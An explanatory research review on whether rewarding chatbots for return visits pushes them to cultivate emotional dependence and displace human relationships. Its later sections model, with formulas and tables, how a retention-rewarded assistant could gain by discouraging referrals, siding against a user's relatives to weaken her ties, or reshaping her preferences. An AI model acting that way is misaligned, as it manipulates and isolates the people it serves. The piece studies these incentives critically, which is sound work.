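# Incentives for Long-Horizon AI Assistants to Cultivate User Dependence and Displace Human Relationships

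## Assistants that return to the same person, and what they are rewarded for

A long-horizon assistant is a conversational AI that talks with the same user over many sessions, often with memory of earlier ones. This can describe general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, whose makers offer the relationship itself as the product. Researchers and lawmakers have begun to ask whether the way companies train and choose these systems pushes them toward making users dependent and taking the place of friends and family.

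Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister over who should look after their father. That evening she writes to an assistant that has last month's conversations in memory, including one about the same sister. The assistant can comfort her, advise her, perhaps by drafting a message, or suggest that she call her sister or a friend who knows them both. Any of these could be a decent reply, and a good reply might mix them. But if the assistant comforts her well, she may come back the next night, whereas she may not need to if she calls her sister and they make up. Whether that difference affects what the assistant learns to write depends on what its developer rewards.

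### Where the reward comes from

A chatbot starts as a model trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. This stage, called pretraining, produces a system that can continue almost any text but isn't reliably useful. Developers then train it further. In the classic method, people read two replies to the same message and mark the better one. The developer uses many such judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a reply and its context and outputs a number estimating how much the raters would like the reply. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The reward is this score, which the chatbot need not know about or want.

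The judge can also be another AI. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training Claude on invented requests for relationship advice, much like the sister's. Claude wrote two replies to each request, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. One fault Anthropic wanted to train out was agreeing that the absent party was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

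In both methods, the reward can cover a single reply. A rater sees the woman's message and two answers and prefers one, and whether she comes back in March doesn't affect the score. The rater may well prefer the answer that tells her to ring her sister. A developer can instead score a whole conversation. A suggestion that sends her to the phone after two messages then lowers the score if longer conversations score higher, but raises it if the score depends on whether her problem goes away. A developer can also score months of use and count each return as a success.

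Over months, the developer also has to decide how much later sessions count now. The discount factor, γ, sets this on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, only the present exchange counts. At 0.9, a reward ten sessions away counts for about 35% of its full value, and one thirty sessions away for about 4%. At 0.99, those figures are about 90% and 74%. For someone who writes every evening, thirty sessions is a month, so at 0.99 a reward next month counts for about three quarters as much as the same reward tonight.

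Companies mainly measure continued use through retention and engagement. Retention is whether a user comes back after a given time, and engagement is how much they use the product, such as messages sent, minutes spent or sessions held. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. This is engagement measured over months, the time scale relevant to long-horizon assistants. It does not show that OpenAI uses these figures in training, and use would also grow this way if the tool became more useful as people learned it.

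A usage figure can shape a model without being part of the reward, though. A company can try two versions of an assistant on different groups of users and release the one that more people come back to. After a dozen such releases, the model will tend to have whatever traits bring people back, even if every reward in training was for a single reply. The argument about dependence can therefore rest on this kind of selection instead of training.

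Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that companies have strong incentives to optimize time spent, message volume and return visits, and that these incentives lead to more agreeable and flattering systems. This is a plausible account of business interest, but it is not evidence that any particular developer rewards its models for return visits, and developers publish little that would show whether they do.

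In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers typically train models on people's approval in brief, isolated exchanges, but people then use those models for months. Warmth that people prefer in a short comparison could build attachment over that time, even if developers never rewarded return visits. An assistant that fosters reliance therefore doesn't prove that its developers rewarded retention. But a per-reply reward has no built-in penalty for sending the user elsewhere, so that part of the argument depends on a long-horizon reward.

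### The claim, and a weaker one

The claim examined here is that rewarding an assistant for continued use makes it more likely to give replies that lead the user to rely on it emotionally, and less likely to make referrals, meaning suggestions that the user turn to a friend, relative or professional. The reward is also claimed to favor displacement, in which time with the chatbot replaces contact with people instead of adding to it.

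Some of these claims could be true and others false. It is close to common sense that emotional reliance brings people back. Referral loses reward only if outside help reduces later visits, and it may not. The woman who makes up with her sister could return next week for help with her taxes, and think better of the assistant for its advice. Displacement also requires human contact to compete with the assistant for the same evenings or the same needs. An incentive model can make these conditions exact, but the example already shows them.

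This claim is easily confused with a weaker one, that lonely or troubled people use chatbots a lot, which is probably true. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compared people with higher and lower scores on the PHQ, a standard questionnaire on symptoms of depression. Among the higher scorers, 2.2% of conversations concerned loneliness or isolation, compared with 0.8% among the lower scorers. The higher scorers also sought support in a larger share of their conversations (11.3% against 5.3%) and had more of them between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% against 9.7%).

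None of that requires an incentive. A library open all night would also attract lonely people, even if it gained nothing from keeping them lonely. The same analysis found that ChatGPT was generally no more sycophantic (agreeing and flattering) toward people with higher scores, which is slight evidence against the idea that the product singles them out. The stronger claim is about how an assistant behaves once such people start using it, and whether a different reward would change that behavior.

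### How common affective use is

Affective use, the use of a chatbot for emotional support, companionship or personal problems, makes up about 3% of conversations on general assistants. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports an automated analysis of roughly 4.5 million conversations, of which 2.9% were affective. Most of those were requests for interpersonal advice or coaching; companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Shi and colleagues give approximately 3% for both ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, which covers nearly 40 million interactions, also reports that affective use is rare and that emotionally expressive use is concentrated in a small group, even among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode.

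The share of AI use that counts as personal depends on the definition. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations by topic and found that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts "Expressing" at 11% of usage, because that category includes exploration and play as well as personal reflection. In Anthropic's 2026 analysis, people asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations. Many of these conversations were about health, careers and money, while 12% were about relationships, which is under 1% of all conversations.

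ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so even 1.9% of them comes to about 340 million a week.

Surveys count people instead of conversations, and their figures are much higher. Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 UK adults about the past year, and 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Several of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, whose *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same figures from the same survey. Among the people who reported any such use, 68% had turned to general-purpose assistants and only 5% to dedicated companion products. The sample matched the census, but participants had signed up for a study that involved talking to an AI, so the true figures could be somewhat lower.

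Estimates of how many Americans use AI for companionship or emotional support depend on what the survey asks. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, about one in five used them for emotional support, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Three months later, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", but its definition included people who had used a language model to amuse themselves. Of those users, 38% said they sometimes chatted with AI just to feel less alone. That is about 10% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure for emotional support.

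The figures of 3% of conversations and 33% of people are compatible because the logs count conversations and the survey counts people. Someone who asks for help with a hundred emails and one broken friendship counts fully in the survey but hardly at all in the logs. For dependence, a more relevant figure than either is the 4% who seek such help every day, about two million British adults, because they would have the most sessions that a reward spread over months could influence.

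### How it starts

Shi and colleagues argue that people usually begin getting emotional support from general assistants by accident, while using them for a task. A worker who wants help with a tense email complains about the colleague who provoked it. Someone drafting an apology text to a partner mentions feeling guilty. A patient preparing questions for the doctor reveals that they are frightened. The assistant responds to the feeling as well as the task, and the user finds this unexpectedly pleasant and says more next time. The assistant is also available at two in the morning, and confiding in it carries little risk of embarrassment or of burdening a friend. Shi and colleagues compare the process to a friendship between coworkers. They think it reinforces itself, and cite a month-long trial in which people who had daily personal conversations with ChatGPT became more willing to take personal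 matters to an AI and less willing to take them to a human.

Part of their evidence for the accidental start is an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom reported that they had not gone looking for one. Because it covers only people who ended up with a companion, it can't show how many others use ChatGPT for a task such as drafting an apology without forming that kind of relationship. Anthropic's 2025 analysis started from ordinary conversations and found that, in longer exchanges, coaching or counseling "occasionally" turned into companionship. That analysis covered only text and did not follow individual users over time.

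Time and voice may both affect whether people treat an assistant as a companion. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed participants over time and found that they mostly treated ChatGPT as an adviser or assistant, but increasingly also as a companion. All but 13.7% of the companion exchanges took place by voice. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, notes that there is little earlier research on what the paper considers the more common case, in which a user lets slip a health worry or a religious doubt while asking for something else.

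The accidental start matters to the incentive argument because the same model, with the same training, handles both the email and the confession. If a developer rewards return visits because they seem a fair sign of useful office work, the reward will also apply to the conversation about the sister. Rewarding length has the same problem. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that conversations about relationships and personal reflection, like those about tutoring and health, tend to run longer than transactional jobs such as translation. A reward that counted messages would therefore score the personal conversations higher than the transactional ones, whether or not they helped the user.

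### Loneliness and isolation

Whether these assistants do good depends partly on whether a researcher measures loneliness, the feeling of lacking connection, or social isolation, which is having little actual contact with people. Someone can feel lonely while living with others, or see almost nobody and not feel lonely.

Researchers usually measure the feeling of loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The full version has twenty items on how often a person feels, for example, left out or short of companionship. Each item is scored from 1 to 4, so totals range from 20 to 80, and a higher total means the person is lonelier. Researchers often use shorter versions with eight or three items. To measure social contact, they often use the Lubben Social Network Scale. On its six-item form, people report how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they can talk to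 about private matters, and how many they could call on for help. They then answer the same questions about friends. Each answer is scored from 0 to 5, and a total below 12 out of 30 suggests a risk of isolation.

A chatbot can improve a person's result on one of these scales while worsening it on the other. Several of the UCLA items do not specify human company, so after a month of evenings with a kind and attentive assistant, the woman could answer honestly and get a better score. The Lubben scale counts only relatives and friends. If she has stopped ringing her sister and the friend, her Lubben score will fall over the same month, and researchers who had given her only the UCLA scale would record a success. The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial treated loneliness and social interaction with real people as separate outcomes, and any test of displacement has to do the same.

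## Telling healthy reliance from harmful dependence

A count of messages or minutes can't settle whether a chatbot harms its user, because heavy reliance can be healthy. People with poor eyesight wear glasses all day, some patients see the same doctor for thirty years, and many people ring a friend every evening. They would all be worse off without what they rely on, but that is no reason to give it up. A chatbot could be like this for some of its heaviest users. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in how a person manages their emotions.

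Usage figures may not distinguish healthy reliance from harmful dependence. Suppose Ruth and Tom each talk to an assistant for half an hour most evenings. Ruth practises telling her manager that she has too much work, plans what to say if he gets defensive, and talks to him the next day. Tom also began by rehearsing a difficult conversation, over a dispute with his brother. But he felt so much better after talking to the assistant that he put off ringing his brother, and he has since stopped having difficult conversations with anyone. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) reports that Reddit users describe rehearsing difficult conversations with chatbots, as Ruth does, and that the same discussions raise worries about dependency.

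### Five criteria, tried on Ruth and Tom

Distress when the chatbot is unavailable is a normal part of a healthy bond as well as the most obvious sign of dependence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) lists four functions that a stable bond serves in attachment theory, the psychology of close ties. People want to stay near the other party, turn to them when upset, use them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and feel distress on separation. Ruth may be quite upset if the service fails the night before she sees her manager, and Tom may be quite upset if it fails on any evening. Their distress shows that the assistant matters to them. Whether they use it as a secure base is a better way to tell them apart, because Ruth goes on to do something hard after using the assistant, while Tom stays in with it.

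The loss-of-control test comes from research on addiction. By the standard Dolan reports, use becomes a problem when people lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite conflict and real-world harm. Tom may never have tried to stop, in which case he would have no failed attempts to report. Ruth, rather than Tom, could fail this test if she rehearses until two in the morning and can't make herself close the app. Tom does meet the crowding-out criterion, but it is better to ask directly how the habit affects the rest of his life.

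A more direct criterion is whether the use leads back to people or away from them. Ruth's use leads to her manager's office, while Tom's leads to another evening with the assistant. This criterion fits the example best and is the most closely related to displacement, but it is hard to apply because it depends on what each of them would have done otherwise. Perhaps Tom would have avoided his brother anyway, or perhaps the brother is a bully and Tom is right to keep away. Tom's chat history may not contain the answer, since people have little reason to tell a chatbot that they have stopped ringing someone.

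Another criterion uses the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's distinction between liking, the pleasure of having something, and wanting, the pull toward getting it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, still show signs of enjoying sugar in their mouths but won't go and get it. Berridge and Robinson think the opposite happens in addiction, where a drug user craves the drug more while enjoying it no more, or even less. A chatbot user shows a similar pattern when they open the app more and more often but enjoy it less and less. *When the market asks no price* treats this combination as a profile of dependency formation, and Kirk and colleagues measured both liking and wanting over four weeks of conversation with an AI.

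The criterion would probably miss Tom, who still enjoys his evenings. It might even pick out Ruth if she dislikes rehearsing but does more of it before a bad week at work, as a student might with revision. Wanting something more while liking it less is a warning sign, but some useful activities also fit that pattern.

The remaining criterion is whether users, on reflection, endorse relying on the assistant in this way. Ruth would say yes. Tom might say that he never meant to lose touch with his brother, or that life is calmer now. This criterion respects people's right to arrange their own lives, which the others do not obviously do, but users' answers depend on what they know. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with "Day", a companion whose conversational goals they did not know about. When they learned those goals, some felt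 empowered and others felt disenchanted. Asking Tom fairly would mean first telling him what the developer rewards.

Months of conversation may also have changed the standards Tom judges by. This problem motivates socioaffective alignment, an idea from Kirk and colleagues. *When the market asks no price* reports their argument that AI needs this new focus once people move from one-off transactions to sustained social engagement. An assistant that does what its user asks is aligned in an ordinary sense. But over a long relationship, it also affects what the user comes to want, so satisfying those wants is weaker evidence that it does the user good. If Tom has come to find human conversation tiring by comparison, he may sincerely endorse an arrangement he would have refused a year ago. It would help to ask people at the start what they would not want to happen, and to compare that with what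 they say later.

### Separating overreliance from harm

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy that separates emotional overreliance from relational harm. The criteria above tend to mix the two, but either can occur without the other. Emotional overreliance is reliance on an AI that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy. Relational harm covers bad outcomes that arise within or through the person's relationship with the AI.

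They built the two halves from separate literature searches. For overreliance, they screened 417 papers and drew 14 behaviors from the 44 they kept. For harm, they drew 35 categories from 69 papers, including some on human friendships, romances and therapy. These categories cover harm to the individual (such as distress or loss of autonomy), to a particular relationship (such as lost trust), and to the person's wider social life.

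They tested the taxonomy on conversations donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI. After removing transcripts that were purely role-played stories, they had 114 left, from 110 people. Three to five coders labeled each message in a transcript separately, and a label counted only if a majority supported it. Sadness about events elsewhere in the user's life did not count as relational harm unless the AI had caused or worsened it. The coders agreed fairly well. The median Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 across the 36 categories where it could be calculated, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The other 13 categories were all harms that never appeared.

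At least one overreliance behavior appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, and at least one relational harm appeared in 10.5%, or 12 transcripts. Five transcripts contained 61% of all the messages that showed one of these behaviors.

The 63.2% figure includes behavior that is not necessarily harmful. The two most common behaviors, treating the AI as a real companion and sharing one's private life, together made up 62% of everything the coders marked as overreliance. Many people do both without any of the compulsion or exclusivity in the definition, and Nguyen and colleagues say that neither is inherently harmful. Relying on the AI for comfort or emotional relief, which is closer to what most people mean by dependence, appeared in 16 transcripts, or 14%. Only five contained a statement that the user now needed other people less.

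The harm half also includes "dependency", so when Nguyen and colleagues report that emotional dependence often occurred together with dependency, they are partly counting the same thing twice. The most common harm was "negative emotions". One example is a woman whose chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, and who despaired because she couldn't afford one. Her distress was real, but the chatbot's advice was probably good.

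Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect the 14 behaviors automatically. They gave three openly available models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) a message with up to five messages on either side, and asked whether it showed a given behavior. Some versions of the test also included seven worked examples from other users. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of real cases a model detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. A setup passed if it scored at least 0.70 and met a second threshold for performance on messages with and without the behavior. At least one setup passed for 12 of the 14 behaviors.

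| Behavior in the user's messages | Transcripts (of 114) | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the AI as a real companion | 58 | 0.70 |
| Shares private life | 35 | 0.85 |
| Trusts the AI's personal advice | 22 | 0.91 |
| Relies on the AI for comfort or relief | 16 | 0.78 |
| Lets the AI judge feelings or major personal choices | 13 | 0.93 |
| Shows an emotion that the AI's words set off | 9 | 0.91 |
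| Gets upset when the AI drops its expected role | 8 | 0.77 |
| Feels hurt or rejected after a conflict with the AI | 6 | 0.78 |
| Calls the AI better than people, or irreplaceable | 5 | 0.96 |
| Has less need or wish to talk to other people | 5 | 0 |
| Says the AI makes them less lonely | 4 | 1.00 |
| Makes the AI part of their identity | 3 | 0.91 |
| Fears losing the AI, or a change in it | 2 | 0.96 |
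| Keeps returning despite trying to stop | 1 | 0 |

These scores probably overstate how well the detectors work. They come from the best of many setups, chosen on the same data used to score them, and some rest on a few messages from two or three people. The test sets also contained one real case for every four other messages, a much higher share than in ordinary conversations. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of other messages. On a test set like that, it would score about 0.86. But the full collection of 12,726 user messages had only 16 claims that the AI was better than people or irreplaceable. The same detector would find about 14 of them and raise more than 600 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be right. Nguyen and colleagues state that their scores do not estimate precision at natural rates.

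The two failures matter more for Ruth and Tom. No setup detected any user needing other people less or returning despite trying to stop. There were only six such messages, so the models may do better with more examples. But the detector would flag both Ruth and Tom, because both would share their private lives and trust the assistant's advice, and it would miss the statement that sets Tom apart, if he ever made it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that tracking usage over time and asking users questions may capture displacement better than analyzing the text of conversations.

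### The dispute over addiction

Some researchers would call Tom's habit, or a more extreme version of it, an addiction. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use within the framework of behavioral addiction, which includes gambling. At the University of British Columbia, Karen Shen and colleagues compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioral addiction, including conflict and relapse. They found three patterns: fantasy role play, emotional attachment and constant information-seeking. In UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, Shen calls their paper the first to make a strong case for AI addiction. But the posts came from people who already described themselves as addicted or feared that they were. They are evidence that some users experience their habit as an addiction, but we can learn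 little from them about how many do or whether a clinician would agree.

The case against calling heavy chatbot use an addiction is partly about measurement. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* counts at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modeled on the criteria for substance use disorders. Such scales can count ordinary habits as symptoms. Someone who thinks about ChatGPT often and uses it more than last year may score on two criteria because their job now involves it. The paper calls for convincing evidence of impaired control and negative consequences, among other things, before heavy use is called addictive. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* adds that these scales may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, such as no longer being able to write a report without help. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* points out that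 addiction to social chatbots has no official clinical diagnosis.

In the 2026 review that Dolan describes, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues go further and question the word "attachment" as well. They examined what 12 original studies of robots and chatbots had measured. People clearly formed bonds that mattered to them, but the studies did not show true attachment, in the sense of the four functions, or a distinct behavioral addiction. This does not rule out such a disorder, because twelve studies spread over care robots, scripted chatbots and modern language models could easily miss one that affects a small share of users. The review was also not exhaustive, and the researchers had to reconstruct how they had selected the studies because the original search logs had not survived.

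The best evidence on the other side comes from studies of what happens when a company changes a companion's personality. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found colder than the previous model. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after these changes. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

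The rise in negative posts proves little by itself, because any unpopular update produces complaints. The expressions of loss are harder to explain that way. They suggest that some users show at least one of the four functions of attachment, distress on separation, which is more than Impram and Szabo's review found established. However, the posts come from committed users, and the researchers measured words, not clinical symptoms. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of companions that companies had altered or shut down, and found similar reports of grief. Those studies show only associations, and most of the reports of distress are users' own accounts rather than formal diagnoses.

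Whether this grief supports the addiction label depends on whether it is more like withdrawal or bereavement. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the reactions of Replika users to withdrawal, but bereavement seems a better comparison. Another supply of the drug will usually satisfy someone in withdrawal, while a grieving person misses somebody in particular. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues describe users who saved their chat histories and tried to recreate the same companion on another platform, which looks more like grief. They also describe people who gradually turned back toward human company after the loss. De Freitas does not think attachment to an AI is a problem in itself, and sees benefits in the security it can give. He points instead to the risk that a company's decisions can now hurt its users emotionally.

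The argument about incentives does not depend on whether reliance on an assistant counts as addiction. Tom could lose his relationship with his brother without ever craving the assistant or relapsing, and a reward for return visits would still apply to the evenings he spends with it.

### Reliance as a way of coping

Another view is that heavy reliance is mostly a response to existing problems. *The adaptive ecological trap*, a study of adolescents, describes a shift in technology research from models of addiction toward models of compensation. In the compensatory model, people go online too much to try to meet needs that the rest of their life leaves unmet. For example, if a teenager talks to a chatbot because they have no one to talk to at school, the dependence a researcher measures is a symptom of loneliness.

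*AI Technology Panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for this. It surveyed adolescents twice and found that mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence did not predict later mental health problems. If chatbots were a major cause of distress in that group, dependence would probably have predicted later problems too. But two surveys can miss an effect that is slow or confined to a few heavy users, and mental health problems are a different outcome from lost friendships.

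Coping can also be harmful. Tom talks to the assistant because he dreads confrontation. This calms him, but the relief also lets him put off ringing his brother for another week. Similarly, a painkiller can help someone put off a dental visit they need, even though painkillers are useful. If the compensatory view is right, the incentive is also more worrying in one respect, because an assistant rewarded for retaining users would gain the most reward from people with the greatest unmet needs.

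### A working definition

From here on, emotional dependence means that a person needs the chatbot to manage their feelings, is distressed when it is unavailable, and suffers harm in other parts of life as a result. All three are required. Reliance is a broader, neutral term. Losing control over use, still wanting to use the chatbot after enjoying it less, and regretting that use are evidence of dependence, but none is required.

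By this definition, Ruth is not dependent, even if she would hate to lose the assistant. Tom is dependent if he can no longer calm down without it and his family ties have suffered as a result. If a week's outage would not bother him, he is not emotionally dependent, though the assistant may still have displaced his brother. This definition is stricter than the taxonomy's definition of overreliance, which does not require harm, and it differs from developers' definitions for their own models. It is also stricter than many questionnaires, so a high score on a "dependence" scale may show only one or two of the definition's three parts.

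## Why a reward for return visits counts against sending people elsewhere

Suppose that every session with the woman who quarreled with her sister earns the assistant a reward of 1, whatever happens in it. After each session she comes back with probability p, or else leaves for good. The next session may never happen, and the discount factor, γ, shrinks its value further, so it is worth γp now. The one after that is worth (γp)², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected discounted reward:

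V = 1 + γp + (γp)² + (γp)³ + … = 1/(1 − γp)

Let γ be 0.95. If the assistant comforts her and talks the quarrel through with her night after night, p might be 0.9, which makes V about 6.90. If it refers her to her sister and the two of them start talking again, p might fall to 0.8, and V to about 4.17. The referral then reduces V by about 2.73 sessions' worth of reward. A ten-point fall in p has this large an effect because p applies after every session. Without discounting, she would have ten sessions on average at 0.9 and five at 0.8.

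Developers can also reward a reply for its own sake, because raters approve of it or because a company worried about lawsuits adds a bonus for referrals. Training then favors the referral only if its immediate reward exceeds the comforting reply's by more than 2.73, a large gap when a whole session is worth 1. If raters preferred the referral by 0.5, half the value of a session, that would offset at most a fall in p from 0.9 to about 0.888.

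These figures assume that the referral changes her habits permanently. If it lowers p only once, after which p goes back to 0.9, the reward from return visits falls by about 0.66, and approval could plausibly outweigh that loss. So an assistant trained this way might still tell people to ring a friend, as long as the suggestion seldom changed their habits much.

The referral could also make her trust the assistant more. If it raised p to 0.92, V would rise to about 7.94, and the same reward would favor referring her.

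| Discount factor γ | Assistant handles it (p = 0.9) | Referral lowers return (p = 0.8) | Referral builds trust (p = 0.92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.67 | 1.85 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 3.57 | 5.81 |
| 0.95 | 6.90 | 4.17 | 7.94 |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 4.81 | 11.21 |

At γ = 0, both choices earn the same reward because only tonight's session counts. At any higher value, the choice with the higher p earns more, and the difference grows with γ. A long horizon therefore discourages referral if referral reduces return visits, and encourages it if referral increases them.

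### What the argument needs

A referral loses reward in training only if the reward counts later sessions, credit for those sessions reaches the reply containing the referral, and the referral makes the user less likely to return.

Later sessions count whenever γ is above 0, but a return visit can also enter the reward directly. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) describe training the recommender of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, to shorten the time until users reopened the app. Because they scored each session by the gap before the next one, their system would learn to shorten that gap even at γ = 0. If a chatbot's developer scored each reply by whether the user came back, the comforting reply would score 0.9 on average and the referral 0.8, even if no other future reward counted.

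It is harder to credit the right reply. If the woman returns on Thursday, it may be because of what the assistant wrote on Tuesday, or because she needs help with a tax form. Cai and colleagues faced delays of hours or days, noise from outside events, and very active users who would have come back anyway. They compared each user's return time with a prediction, and trained separate policies (rules for choosing what to show) for more and less active users. They applied no discount within a session, so that a quick return counted as much for the first set of videos as for the last. Between sessions they used a discount factor of 0.95, as in the example above, because it worked best on their system.

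Counting later sessions helped. In a simulator built from logs of short-video use, raising γ from 0 to 0.9 cut the average time to return from 2.00 days to 1.96. On the live app, the full method eventually led people to open Kuaishou 0.45% more often than the method it was tested against. These gains are small, though the company regards much smaller ones as significant. The system adjusted only eight numbers, the weights it used to rank videos. A chatbot's replies differ in far more ways, so a developer would probably need much more data to learn which ones brought people back.

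The formula can't determine whether a referral makes a user less likely to return. That is an empirical question, and the answer depends on whether the user has anyone to turn to, whether that person helps, and whether their help replaces the assistant's. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 US adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. For most of them, the chatbot filled gaps in their other support, such as hours when a therapist was unavailable or worries that seemed too small to bring to a friend. One had given up therapy partly because of the cost, so telling that person to see a therapist might not change p at all.

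There is also some evidence that using chatbots displaces contact with people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports that giving up AI increased people's contact with others. The argument also requires the reverse, that more contact with people reduces use of the assistant. That doesn't necessarily follow if people had simply been using the assistant too much. A developer could test this on its own product by randomly varying how often the assistant makes referrals and counting how many users remain in each group some months later.

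### When advice changes the user's other relationships

An assistant's advice can also make the woman's social life worse, whereas the calculation so far treats it as fixed until a referral improves it. Suppose that p is 0.8 while her ties to her family and friends are strong, and 0.9 once they are weak, because she then has fewer people to talk to. An assistant that leaves strong ties alone can expect a reward of 4.17. If it instead takes her side against her sister every night, and each such session has a 10% chance of weakening her ties for good, the expected reward rises to about 4.82. This advice would still raise the expected reward if she liked it less, as long as each reply that took her side lost no more than about a fifth of a session's reward. At γ = 0, any loss of approval would make the advice lower the expected reward.

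In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a general way to find incentives of this kind. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what, and different kinds of node represent the system's decision, its utility (here, the reward) and everything else. The system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the decision's effect on that variable, taken separately from its other effects, changes the expected utility of every optimal policy. The incentive is called "instrumental" because controlling the variable is a means of getting reward. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

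Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system can gain by changing opinions. In the assistant's case, the reply affects the woman's outside ties, those ties affect her next visit, and the visit affects the reward. If the only reward is a stranger's rating of a single reply, her ties have no effect on it.

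As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the diagram does not show how strong the incentive is. It also does not show whether the incentive is to strengthen or weaken friendships. If people with close friends used assistants more, perhaps to plan birthdays and trips, the same path would reward an assistant for strengthening friendships. The claim that it rewards weakening them depends on people with weaker ties returning more often.

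Some indirect evidence supports that assumption. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, note that loneliness or poor relationships often come before stronger attachment to an AI, which could create a cycle of growing reliance at the expense of human bonds. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who were more engaged with a companion early on tended to be more engaged later, and that this later engagement was associated with lower well-being. The paper suggests that a companion that is nearly always available may make the give and take of human relationships feel like hard work by comparison, so that displacement leads to more displacement. The full cycle is a conjecture in both papers, and neither shows that a chatbot's advice weakened people's friendships and that they returned to the chatbot as a result.

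### When the user's preferences change too

An assistant may also change what its user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this. Instead of using a fixed reward function to score each action, it makes the score also depend on the person's current "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the AI's actions can change. Under the paper's definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have without the AI.

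In the simplest example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one he is shown −100, but seeing it changes him so that he rates later ones +100. If the objective is the sum of his ratings at the time he gives them, influencing Bob is a bad choice over one step, breaks even over two, and is the better choice over three or more.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the original one. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the person's preferences change than without the change, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy will change them. Persuading the person may reduce reward at first, but the later gain continues and eventually outweighs that one-time loss. Discounting limits this effect. With a discount factor of 0.95, the whole future is worth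 at most 20 sessions, so a large enough initial loss would still prevent the change.

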